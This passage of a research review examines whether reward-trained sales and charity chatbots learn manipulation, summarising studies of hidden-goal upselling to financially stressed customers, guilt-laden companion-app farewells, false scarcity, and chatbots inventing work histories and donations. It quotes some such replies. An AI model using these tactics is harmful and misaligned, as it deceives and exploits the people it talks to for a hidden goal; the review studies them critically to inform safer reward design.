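The performance figures all come from the vendor and include 96.7% accuracy and a 43.2% rise in conversion among sellers who used the tool in a 90-day trial with 217 sellers and 12,433 conversations. Nandakishor gives no margin of error for the rise and does not describe the conversations used to measure accuracy. If those conversations were also synthetic, the 96.7% measures how well the predictor anticipates customers invented by GPT-4o. Chen's results suggest that such customers may stay interested when real ones would leave, so a predictor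 trained on them could advise a seller to keep pushing.

The trial measured customer satisfaction, which reportedly rose by 9%, but not what sellers said to win the extra sales. An accurate predictor of sales would not measure this either, and would score an invented discount highly if such discounts close sales.

### Sales chatbots in live shops

The best field evidence on sales comes from *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed experiments at a large cross-border shopping platform. In September and October 2023, the platform randomly divided 44,614 customers who had asked for help before buying. Two thirds reached a chatbot built on a language model, and the rest got an automatic message saying that no one was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%.

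The gain came from more people buying, while the amount each buyer spent stayed about the same, so there is no sign that the chatbot talked buyers into bigger orders. Return rates and product ratings did not get worse, though they might have if the chatbot had often misled people. But Fang and colleagues could not see the conversations, so they can't say how much the chatbot informed customers and how much it pressured them. Customers in the control group had no one to ask, so any competent answer about sizes or delivery might have produced much of the gain.

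*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, an agent that a company did train on sales. Javo started from an open-weight Qwen model. It was first trained to imitate sellers in real commercial conversations, then trained on 190,000 pairs of seller messages from similar points in a conversation. In each pair, the preferred message was followed by progress, such as a booking, and the other was followed by the customer stalling or leaving. A third set of examples taught it not to offer unauthorised discounts or make claims that the shop's catalogue didn't support.

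Between May and September 2026, the company randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to an agent running GPT-5.2, to no agent or, on some sites, to human staff. Tannenbaum reports that Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo converted 21.6% more than the GPT-5.2 agent did. Human auditors read about 2,000 conversations with each agent.

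| Measure | Javo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orders returned | 4.0% | 4.1% (no agent) |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | 0.20 (no agent) |
| Messages with an unsupported claim | 0.15% | 0.56% (GPT-5.2) |
| Messages with false scarcity, false urgency or invented popularity | 0.01% | 0.05% (GPT-5.2) |

On these figures, an agent trained on sales progress sold more and made fewer false claims than one that was only prompted. But both agents were told not to use false scarcity or urgency, and a filter checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them. The trial therefore tests sales training only with these safeguards in place. The pressure rates are also based on very few messages. A typical conversation had six to eight messages, so 0.01% is about one message in the whole audit and 0.05% is about three.

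Tannenbaum also trained a version of Javo without the examples that taught restraint about discounts and claims, and tested it on a benchmark of shop tasks that require following store policy. It completed 58% of them, compared with 65% for the untrained Qwen model and 73% for the full version. Sales training alone seems to have made the agent worse at following the rules. With simulated customers, the version without those examples sold about as well as the full one, so the restraint had little effect on sales.

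Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, many of the websites in the trial came through the company's own network, and no outsider reviewed the statistics. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent and 16.9% higher than with the GPT-5.2 agent. Oddly, this would mean that offering the GPT-5.2 agent lowered revenue by about 6%. Tannenbaum acknowledges in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (2026) that the trial can't show which part of Javo's behaviour produced the sales.

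### Upselling to people in difficulty

A company could not tell from average order values whether its chatbot was upselling only to the customers least able to refuse. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models for this kind of targeting, using invented customers. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options, such as whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher from an airline. They recorded which option each model recommended without instructions to favor either, then told it in a hidden prompt to get the customer to take the other one.

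Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal. In the nine open-weight models, the share of replies that steered the customer towards it rose from 13.9% without the instruction to 54.1% with it. The share reached 69.3% when the prompt also included a reward of 100 points for success and an instruction to think about what the customer wanted and feared. The points existed only in the prompt, and no training took place.

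Each customer also mentioned something personal. One version of a message said that money was extremely tight, and a matching version said that money was not an issue. Jiang and colleagues counted how often a reply used the remark as a reason to accept the hidden goal, then compared the two versions. For example, if the instruction raised this rate from 2% to 20% for customers short of money and from 1% to 9% for the others, the increases would be 18 and 8 points. The 10-point difference would measure how much the model targets money trouble.

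In the open-weight models, the actual increase in exploitation was 10.4 points for customers with money trouble and 6.7 points for those who said they were too anxious to think straight. When the hidden goal was a more expensive or faster option, anxiety increased exploitation by 14.5 points. One model told the airline customer to take the voucher "considering how tight things are right now", although the refund was worth almost three times as much.

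The chatbots used flattery, along with appeals to authority and popularity, mainly on customers who said they didn't understand the subject. But they exploited claims of knowing the subject well slightly more often than admissions of not understanding it. With customers who had nobody to talk to, the chatbots most often offered to be the one they could rely on.

Two OpenAI models behaved differently. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the goal. GPT-5.4-mini sometimes did, but it exploited customers' money trouble less often than their financial comfort, and it advised one customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. So instructions to sell don't have to produce this kind of targeting. Jiang and colleagues studied single replies and didn't track purchases, so the audit shows how often chatbots try to exploit people but not how often they succeed.

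### Guilt and false scarcity

Most of the measured evidence on guilt comes from companion apps. These apps earn money from subscriptions, extras and advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with each of six apps and then said goodbye, 200 times per app.

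In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to a goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59.0% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. In about a third of the manipulative replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, and in a fifth it suggested that leaving would hurt it. In others, it hinted at something the user would miss or described physically holding the user back. The audit can't show whether the companies trained their chatbots to do this, prompted them to, or simply didn't prevent it.

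De Freitas and colleagues also tried such replies on 1,161 American adults at the end of a 15-minute chat. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after an ordinary farewell, 42 seconds when the chatbot said that it existed only for them and needed them, and 98 seconds when it said that it had one more thing to tell them. Curiosity explained the longest stays, and many other people replied only to be polite or to object. According to their own ratings, neither guilt nor enjoyment made people stay longer. The experiment measured how long people stayed and offered them nothing to buy.

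There is even less evidence on false scarcity. *DarkBench* (2025), a test for manipulative design in chatbots, leaves out fake scarcity, fake urgency and confirmshaming, which means wording a refusal so that people feel bad about choosing it. The stated reason for omitting scarcity is that it usually concerns products rather than conversation. That is reasonable for a general assistant but not for a chatbot that sells hotel rooms. Tannenbaum's auditors show how to measure false scarcity in sales, by checking a claim that only two rooms are left against the hotel's booking data. Their instructions also had a label for pushing again after a clear refusal, but the published results give no separate figure for it.

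## Do pressure tactics work on people?

A charity could avoid the flaws of simulated donors by rewarding its dialogue agent for real donations during training. Whether the agent would then learn to manipulate depends on what people respond to. Experiments with people have found little evidence that pressure raises more money than information does, but they also show that people rarely notice when the information is wrong.

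### Chatbots against professional fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm. Between 2016 and 2023, the firm's team had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors for Save the Children, the charity used in the experiment. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes for persuasiveness.

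The chatbot ran on Claude Opus 4.6 without additional training. The researchers prompted it to use only one strategy, which was to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Each listener exchanged typed messages with either the chatbot or a canvasser for about ten minutes, without being told which. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

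The chatbot raised the average gift by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, compared with 6.6 points for the canvassers. These figures come from the November 2026 version of the paper. Some summaries still use the June version's figures of 17.2 and 6.4 points.

In September 2026, typically about four and a half months after the conversation, the researchers gave returning participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and it could have missed a small lasting effect. As with opinion change, a reward calculated at the end of the chat would not measure whether the effect lasts.

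The experiment shows that a chatbot can raise a lot of money without being told to apply pressure. It doesn't show that pressure would have raised less, because the researchers gave the chatbot only one strategy. The canvassers also worked under unfamiliar conditions. They had to type, couldn't paste in prepared text, and couldn't start writing while they waited for a reply.

### What listeners said about the tactics

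After the conversation, listeners rated how strongly they had experienced seven possible influences on their giving. These included emotional activation (empathy or moral outrage), commitment escalation (the persuader leading them from a small promise to a larger one), and anticipated regret (expecting to feel bad later for not having acted).

The chatbot scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although its prompt asked for only one of them. In the June version of the paper, the largest gaps were 15.0 points for making a concrete plan to give, 12.6 for commitment escalation and 10.3 for facts about impact.

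These ratings can't establish whether the chatbot began using pressure tactics on its own. Listeners also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, and a good general impression can raise every rating. A fact can also produce a feeling without any emotional appeal. For example, someone who learns that a small gift pays for a child's vaccine may feel sympathy and expect to regret keeping the money. Researchers would have to assign the tactics at random to find out which influence mattered.

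Three of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in their petition experiments come close to pressure tactics. The emotional strategy used vivid imagery and appeals to injustice, and the regret strategy had listeners imagine how they would feel if they failed to act. Identity labelling meant telling listeners that they were the kind of person who acts on their values, which resembles flattering a hesitant donor by calling them generous.

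All three raised the share of people who signed, but by at most about four percentage points more than the weakest strategy, facts about the issue. Facts about the impact of acting fell within the same range. Appeals to emotion and regret can also be honest, since a listener may have good reason to expect regret.

In the same experiment, listeners also chose whether 25 pence set aside for charity went to the petition's sponsor, to the charity evaluator GiveWell or to neither. The choice cost them nothing. Across all the strategies, the persuasive chats raised the share choosing the sponsor by 6.1 percentage points.

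### Listeners barely notice false claims

In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which is the most important result for anyone designing a reward. The correlation was only 0.05, which accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation. A trainer would need roughly 3,100 conversations for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. Listeners' reactions therefore give almost no information about honesty, and collecting more of them would help little.

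The number of claims a persuader made also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. If listeners had discounted the false claims, the number of accurate ones should have been the better predictor. This evidence is not conclusive, because an automated system checked the claims, and its mistakes would make the accurate count a noisier measure even if only true claims persuaded anyone.

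How much the AI writes affects how well it persuades. In arguments about British policies, researchers limited the AI to the pace and message length of championship debaters. In the June version, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points. Debaters who had practised with a coaching tool could then match the limited AI.

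If giving more information persuades people more and listeners can't spot false claims, a persuader that runs out of true facts can still gain by making some up. But more information need not mean less accuracy. Some of the AI models in these experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

### A chatbot told to manipulate

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing pressure directly. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investing and health supplements.

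The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. In the first, Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to pursue it using specific manipulative cues. In the second, it had the same kind of goal but no instructions to use the cues, and they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In the third, people read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a chatbot.

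The eight cues came from El-Sayed and colleagues' earlier work:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, or turning the listener against another group
- making listeners doubt their environment
- making listeners doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

In the policy conversations, an LLM judge found at least one of the cues in 30.3% of replies when the model had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had not. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common.

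Participants then made decisions that seemed to involve their own money. In the policy experiments, they could give up part of a bonus (£3 in Britain and $3 in the United States) to support a civic group that shared their final view. The groups were fictitious and no donation took place, but participants believed they were giving up the money. The investors could stake a smaller bonus on their chosen strategy, and the health participants could trade theirs for a supplement trial.

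Telling the chatbot to manipulate people did not make them significantly more likely to act on any of the six behavioural measures, which covered money and softer commitments such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. In the policy experiments, neither version of the chatbot raised significantly more in donations than the information cards did. In the investing experiments, both versions got more people to stake their bonus than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two.

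The results for beliefs were less reassuring, because the version told to manipulate strengthened more people's existing leanings about the investments and changed more people's preferred supplement. Akbulut and colleagues measured the cues only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows how much pressure tactics contributed to these two results.

Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief and behaviour, while othering and making people doubt their environment were correlated with more change in belief. These correlations were not corrected for the number of tests. The model may also have used guilt when a listener was already resisting, as people may have done in the PersuasionForGood conversations.

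If the correlations do reflect cause and effect, they matter more to a trainer than the comparison between the two prompts. That comparison tests all the cues together, so one that aids persuasion and one that hinders it could cancel out. Reinforcement learning can separate the cues. A persuader trained on these listeners might stop using guilt but keep turning them against other people, which the average effect of all the cues would not have predicted.

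Results from one country didn't carry over well to another. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, they were more likely to commit money even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. A reward based on money could therefore rank the same conversations differently from one based on belief, depending on where the listeners live.

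### Written appeals and personal stories

Two other projects studied one-way written appeals instead of conversations. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans six short social media posts for real cancer charities, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5. The 658 participants in the first experiment and 642 in the second could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

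| Experiment | Human writers | Share of bonus per human post | Share per GPT-4.5 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Students and graduates trained in behavioural science | 12.7% | 14.2% |
| Second | Members of the public, with a $10 prize for the best posts | 10.5% | 13.3% |

Both differences are statistically significant but less than a third of a cent per post. Participants also saw all six posts together, so part of the gain may be money that would otherwise have gone to another charity on the page.

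The model's posts used more positive, emotional and moral language than the human ones. Negative language didn't differ reliably, so grim or accusing language doesn't explain the extra money. The model's posts also had longer words and a more varied vocabulary, and Caffier and colleagues compared the wording only after the fact, so any of these features could be responsible. The instructions to the model and the human writers allowed emotional language and ruled out false claims.

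Thomas Talhelm and colleagues found that the way a story is told had much larger effects. According to Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?*, they gave 345 people an appeal on behalf of a seriously ill girl, written either in her own voice ("I") or about her ("she"). They presented the fundraiser as either an AI or a human. Participants had 100 tokens to keep or give away, which the researchers later converted into real money.

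| Fundraiser | Average gift, first person | Average gift, third person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 tokens | 44.8 tokens |
| Human | 50.2 tokens | 74.7 tokens |

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers* (2025) reports that a first-person story raised the AI fundraiser's average by 25 tokens and lowered the human's by about the same amount. In a second study, with 355 people and a bereaved student, empathic concern (the sympathy people feel at someone else's suffering) explained the pattern, but the fundraiser's perceived credibility did not. The paper adds that the pattern disappears when readers can't identify the person in need.

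Talhelm suggests that people suspect human fundraisers of bias, and that an AI can move people with a personal story without raising the same suspicion. Participants did rate human fundraisers as more manipulative than AI ones, even when the appeals were identical.

Training an agent on such gifts would strongly reward it for speaking as the victim. This can be honest if a real person has told their story and agreed to its use. But the sick girl in the first study was fictional, and if participants believed she was real, an invented victim drew generous gifts. The trained chatbots that claimed to have children of their own made a similar appeal to empathy.

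### Where simulated listeners differ

Pressure might still appear in training because simulated listeners reward things that people don't. Chen and colleagues compared language models with the Reddit users whose minds had or hadn't changed, and also looked at how the replies were written. In the table, a figure above 1 means that a feature was associated with more persuasion, and below 1 with less.

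| Feature of the reply | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Content that goes beyond the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Inclusive words, such as "we" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

New material was more persuasive to people, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. An agent trained on simulated listeners could therefore learn to repeat the listener's own topics when new information would persuade a person better. But people were also more persuaded by long replies and confident wording, which an agent can produce even when it is wrong.

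*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* reports an experiment in which people gave their opinion after every message from GPT-5 in a conversation. About half barely changed their opinion. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then went partway back. A language model only prompted to play the listener did not reproduce these patterns well. An LLM judge gave its conversations 64.7 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80.0 for conversations with real people.

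The researchers built a more structured listener that stores a probability for each of several related beliefs. It breaks a message into separate arguments and adjusts the beliefs they affect before replying. This version scored 81.3. With a deliberately naive persuader, the plain simulated listener moved slightly towards the persuader's position, while the structured one moved slightly away. A trainer could therefore reward or punish the same weak argument depending on the listener. The choice of listener also changed how leading models ranked as persuaders.

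The two lines of research agree less on appeals to authority. Chen and colleagues found that models give credibility more weight than people do. In the GPT-5 conversations, and in 750 debates from an earlier study, appeals to authority were associated with slightly less opinion change among people. That would make the invented experts in the courtroom experiment less effective on real listeners. However, the Reddit users were persuaded more often when a reply combined an appeal to credibility with other appeals, so people don't always discount authority.

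A simulated listener can seem human and still respond to appeals differently from a person. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), which covers charity persuasion and emotional support, three annotators judged 50 pairs of human and simulated conversations. They labelled 48% human and 32% simulated, and could not decide about the other 20%. This tests whether the simulated user writes like a person, but not whether it gives more after a guilt trip than a person would.

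Simulated listeners may also lead a chatbot to use more pressure tactics. When Akbulut and colleagues generated conversations with synthetic participants, the chatbot used manipulative cues more often than it did with people. They think this is probably because synthetic participants converse differently. Training with simulated listeners would then start with more examples of pressure to reinforce.

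Real listeners can also learn to resist persuasion. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people play the part of a language model in training before they met persuasive agents, in scenarios that included a donation request and a hotel recommendation. The exercise reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Among those who were persuaded, people who had done the exercise gave more to the charity, so it hadn't simply made them unwilling to spend. If a reward is based on how the public responds, the tactics it favours might change as more people understand how chatbots work.

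### Do people reward information or volume?

This evidence may mean that people reward information, and that models learn to use pressure mostly from training on simulated listeners. A chatbot prompted to give facts raised three times as much extra money as professional fundraisers did. Telling a model to manipulate people did not get significantly more money from them, and guilt and fear were associated with less success. Real customers of a matchmaking service also resisted sales pushes more than simulated customers did.

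The other interpretation is that people reward a larger number of claims without checking whether they are true. If so, replacing simulated listeners with real donors would remove some of the reward for pressure but leave most of the reward for fabrication. Three findings support this interpretation. Accuracy has a near-zero correlation with listeners' reactions, people give weight to length and confident wording, and in the 2025 experiments on political opinion, messages with more claims tended to be more persuasive, whatever the quality of the claims.

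The two interpretations are compatible because they concern different tactics. Pressure can lower a reward based on donations, since a donor who feels pressured may give less. But a donor who believes an invented statistic has no reason to give less because of it. The evidence that people fail to punish fabrication is stronger than the evidence that they punish pressure, which rests mainly on correlations and on one comparison of a set of cues as a whole.

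Researchers have tested few of the individual tactics with money at stake:

| Tactic given to an AI persuader | Experiment | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about what a gift achieves | Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | How much of a £1 bonus to give |
| A first-person story | Chicago Booth | How many tokens, worth real money, to give |
| Emotion, regret, growing commitments or identity labels | Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Whether to sign, and which charity got 25 pence |
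| Eight manipulative cues together | Akbulut and colleagues | Whether to give up a bonus, as they believed |
| Guilt alone | De Freitas and colleagues | How long to stay in a chat |
| Invented facts | Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study | What to think about a policy |
| A false deadline or false scarcity alone | None | |
| Insincere praise alone | None | |

No published experiment appears to have measured real-money donations after a chatbot used guilt alone, a false deadline, false scarcity, insincere praise or invented facts in conversation. This gap matters most for false deadlines and false scarcity, because fundraisers and shops can add them to almost any request.

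The gap exists partly because researchers can't ethically lie to people and keep their money. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this problem by having participants make decisions while they believe their bonus is at stake, then explaining the deception afterwards without taking the money. The same design could test one tactic at a time.

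## Do politeness and empathy rewards make persuasion less manipulative?

If listeners punish pressure only weakly, a designer can try to discourage it directly by adding scores for politeness and empathy to the persuasion score. The usual method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a number for its importance and adds up the results:

reward = 0.5 × persuasion + 0.25 × politeness + 0.25 × empathy

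Suppose a charity persuader holds three conversations, and each gets a score from 0 to 1 on all three qualities:

| Conversation | Persuasion | Politeness | Empathy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and plain | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| False and badgering | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.575 |
| False and warm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

A reward for persuasion alone would rank both false conversations above the honest one. Adding rewards for politeness and empathy moves the badgering conversation to last place, but the warm false one still scores 0.25 higher than the honest one. Persuasion accounts for 0.15 of that gap, and politeness and empathy account for the other 0.10.

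Changing the weights doesn't help, because the warm, false conversation scores higher on every term and so ranks first under any positive weights. None of the terms measures truth, so a persuader trained on this reward would learn to stop badgering people but could go on lying to them.

### Two donation chatbots from 2022

Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Patna built two early systems of this kind. *Empathetic Persuasion* (Samad, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) added an emotion term to the reward of a donation chatbot. Later that year, *PEPDS* (Mishra, Samad and colleagues, 2022) added politeness as well. Both started from the same kind of GPT-2 chatbot that Shi and colleagues had used, a tiny model by 2026 standards.

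| Term | What earns the reward | Weight in the empathy chatbot | Weight in the polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Expressing the same emotion as the human persuader did at that point | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Persuasion | Using the same persuasion strategy as the human | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Politeness | Using the same kind of politeness as the human | None | 0.2 |
| Coherence | Wording close to the human's reply | 0.1 | 0.1 |
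| Non-repetition | Not repeating the chatbot's previous reply | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every term except the last compares the chatbot's reply with what a person wrote at the same point in a PersuasionForGood conversation. The "persuasion" term therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone donates, and no listener reacts to the chatbot during training. Neither system is rewarded for outcomes, so we can't learn from them how politeness or empathy rewards would affect a persuader rewarded for donations.

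A classifier estimates the probability p that the chatbot's reply has the same label as the human's. In the empathy chatbot, the emotion and persuasion terms are both:

term = p − 2 × (1 − p)

The formula penalises doubtful matches heavily. A reply with a 90% chance of matching earns 0.7, one with a 50% chance loses 0.5, and the break-even point is two thirds. But more than half of the empathy chatbot's reward depends on an emotion classifier that was right only 58% of the time when choosing among 23 emotions. The polite chatbot's classifiers were more accurate, at 67% for emotion, 73% for persuasion strategy and 90% for politeness.

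The researchers chose the weights by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The empathy chatbot had a perplexity of 11.25 with the chosen weights, and almost the same, 11.26, when the emotion weight was cut from 0.55 to 0.1 and the persuasion weight raised to 0.7. The weights don't measure how much empathy is good for listeners, or even how much of it persuades them.

After training, a classifier checks each of the polite chatbot's replies for empathy, and a second model rewrites the ones that lack it. In one conversation, the listener says they still have to think about donating. The chatbot drafts a reply asking whether they have ever given to charity, and the second model adds "That is understandable" before the same question.

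### Did the added terms work?

Both papers report that the chatbots became more persuasive and more empathetic:

| Chatbot | Who rated it | Persuasiveness (out of 5) | Empathy (out of 5) | Agreed to donate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' chatbot | Not stated separately | 2.98 | Not rated | 61% |
| Empathy chatbot | 20 users | 3.91 | 3.51 | 68% |
| Polite chatbot, without rewriting | Three staff members | 3.39 | 3.91 | 64% |
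| Polite chatbot, with rewriting | Three staff members | 3.77 | 4.21 | 67% |

The first row matches the figures Shi and colleagues published for their own test, so it probably comes from there. Comparing the online workers in that test with 20 people recruited by another laboratory gives only weak evidence about the reward's effect. If each of the 20 users had one conversation, the true rate for the empathy chatbot could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 84%. Shi and colleagues' version without RL reached 72%, more than either later system.

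The polite chatbot's 67% is even weaker evidence. Dalmiere and colleagues cite it as a donation rate, but it comes from three employees of the research group assessing 40 dialogues. The comparison between the last two rows is fairer, because the same people rated both versions. It suggests the rewriting made replies seem warmer and more convincing, but the three-point difference in donations is far too small to interpret.

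There is little sign that the politeness term changed the chatbot's politeness. Its replies matched the human's kind of politeness 41% of the time, while random guessing among the three kinds would match a third of the time. Mishra and colleagues give no figure for the chatbot before training. Human raters gave it 4.03 for consistent politeness, but the paper describes that scale as running from 1 to 3, so the score is hard to interpret.

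### Top marks for an invented career

The printed conversations include false claims and emotional pressure that these ratings don't capture. In one, a listener asks the polite chatbot whether Save the Children is legitimate. The chatbot says it has been working with the charity for two years, and wrongly places the charity's headquarters in Nairobi. When the listener later hesitates to donate, the chatbot asks, "Do you really care about children?" The listener says yes and soon offers 50 cents.

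The user gave this conversation 5 out of 5 for persuasiveness, 4 for empathy and 3 for politeness, which is the highest mark if that scale stops at 3. The chatbot's false work history and guilt-inducing question lowered its ratings little, if at all. In another highly rated conversation, the chatbot claims to donate at least $2 every month.

The empathy chatbot also makes promises it can't keep. It tells one listener that it is thinking of giving $1, and the listener decides to do the same. But it is candid with another listener who asks whether the charity is trustworthy, replying that it isn't a member and can't confirm the charity's reports. That listener gave 30 cents and rated the chatbot 4 for persuasiveness and 3 for empathy.

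Like those of Shi and colleagues' chatbot, these lines probably came from imitating human persuaders, and the new reward terms did not remove them. Samad and colleagues acknowledge that their system needs fact-checking and that others could use the same emotion labels to manipulate people.

### Later systems

Researchers have since applied the idea beyond donations. *PAL to Lend a Helping Hand* (Mishra, Priya and Ekbal, 2023) applies politeness and empathy to counselling. *GENTEEL-NEGOTIATOR* (Priya, Chigrupaatii and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent that negotiates travel packages and electronics for politeness, coherence, engagingness and a suitable bargaining strategy. The negotiation system learns to recognise politeness partly from markers such as "thank" and "understand", which can accompany false statements as well as true ones. Zeng and colleagues' 2026 donation reward has no term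 for politeness or empathy.

*PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to sell motor insurance. The reward combines five terms: a suitable persuasion strategy, attention to what the customer wants, relevance, non-repetition, and an LLM judge's rating of how persuasive and engaging the reply is. Empathy has no term of its own, but the agent's replies became noticeably warmer. The version trained only by imitation lists what a policy covers, while the RL version tells a motorcyclist that "we've got your back wherever the road takes you". A customer could take that as a promise about cover, and the reward includes no check of such statements against the policy.

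With the largest model, human raters scored the RL version 4.54 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 3.10 for imitation alone. The raters judged replies inserted into existing conversations, with no customer deciding whether to buy. The reward had limited influence on the wording because it trained only a selector, which chooses which of four helper models, such as one that detects the customer's mood, supply notes to the writing model. The writing model learned only to imitate reference replies.

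*PIRsuader* (Gollapalli and Ng, 2025) instead leaves pressure, scarcity and appeals to loyalty off the list of moves its chatbot can choose. The chatbot encourages people with type 2 diabetes to consider insulin after a doctor has recommended it. RL rewards it for choosing moves that people find persuasive and that a language model predicts will make the patient more willing. Raters assessed empathy only afterwards. If the reward is a weighted sum of persuasion and politeness, a large enough gain in persuasion can offset some rudeness, whereas the agent can't choose a move that isn't on its list. The language model that turns the move into words could still add pressure.

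### When do these terms help?

Politeness can protect listeners from manipulation that is rude. Mishra and colleagues draw on a theory of politeness that describes ways to make requests less awkward for the listener. One of these, negative politeness, avoids imposing, for instance by making clear that the listener is free to refuse. Rewarding an agent for this would discourage it from telling a single mother that other people's children matter more than her own needs, as Shi and colleagues' chatbot did.

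The polite chatbot's reward is a poor version of this idea. Its classifier sorts every reply into one of three kinds of politeness and has no label for rudeness, so the reward can't penalise rudeness as such. It also gives full credit for copying the human persuader's approach, including when a different one would have left the listener freer to refuse. The non-repetition term is meant to discourage the crudest badgering, but it measures shared words between one reply and the next. An agent could ask for money five times in five different ways and lose little. (As printed, the formula in both papers adds this overlap to the reward, which would encourage repetition, though the text makes clear that the researchers meant to penalise it.)

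Empathy can also make persuasion more honest by revealing which facts matter to the listener. In one of the hospital conversations that Gollapalli and Ng used, a patient says that insulin injections would feel uncomfortable. The doctor asks why, learns that the patient has had many blood tests, and so explains that insulin needles are finer than the ones used to take blood.

### When do they make things worse?

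Empathy and praise are themselves means of influence. The polite chatbot's reward covers positive politeness, which Mishra and colleagues describe as making listeners feel good about themselves or their interests. That description fits both ordinary friendliness and telling a hesitant donor how generous they are. Rewarding an agent for such remarks, and rewarding it further if they persuade, gives it two incentives to flatter.

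A chatbot can earn the same double reward by inventing experiences. One that claims to have a daughter and to know what hunger is like may sound more empathetic than one that admits it is a program. The emotion term does not distinguish sincere stories from made-up ones. Its labels include guilt, caring and trust, and a match on any of them earns the same reward.

A better measure of empathy would solve only part of this. *PERM* (2026), a reward model for emotional support, separately scores whether the model has understood the other person's feelings, how it expresses empathy, and whether the person feels better. It treats stock phrases such as "I know how you feel" as weak. To discourage empty sympathy, it also scores how coherent and informative the conversation would seem to a bystander. *PERM* would probably give "That is understandable" a low score, but a fluent, informative conversation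 can still contain invented facts.

### Does warmth reduce accuracy?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of warmth in a controlled experiment. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer without changing their meaning. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations and asked the models questions with known answers, on subjects such as medicine and conspiracy theories.

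| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11 points |

Fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to cause the drop in accuracy. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests could miss the problem. Prompting models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

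This experiment used imitation instead of RL, and the models were answering questions, not persuading anyone. Agreeing with a user's mistake also differs from introducing one, as a persuader might. If a donor wrongly believes that a charity wastes its money, a warmer persuader might agree and lose the donation. Still, the models became less accurate even though the rewritten replies they imitated were supposed to keep the original facts, so a designer can't assume that a warmth reward will leave honesty unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they did not test this.

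### What would a proper test measure?

Researchers would need to train three copies of one model to persuade, using the same outcome reward, and add only a politeness reward to the first, only an empathy reward to the second and neither to the third. The two rewards need separate tests because politeness might reduce pressure while empathy increases flattery, and combining them would hide both effects.

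Each persuader would work from a fixed fact sheet, so that judges could count fabrications. The judges would also need to count false claims of personal experience as manipulative, along with guilt and insincere praise, which Wei and colleagues list as acceptable. Real listeners should say what they believe about the charity afterwards, and whether they would still give after learning which claims were false. Asking them only whether they liked the agent would again reward agents that are warm but lie.

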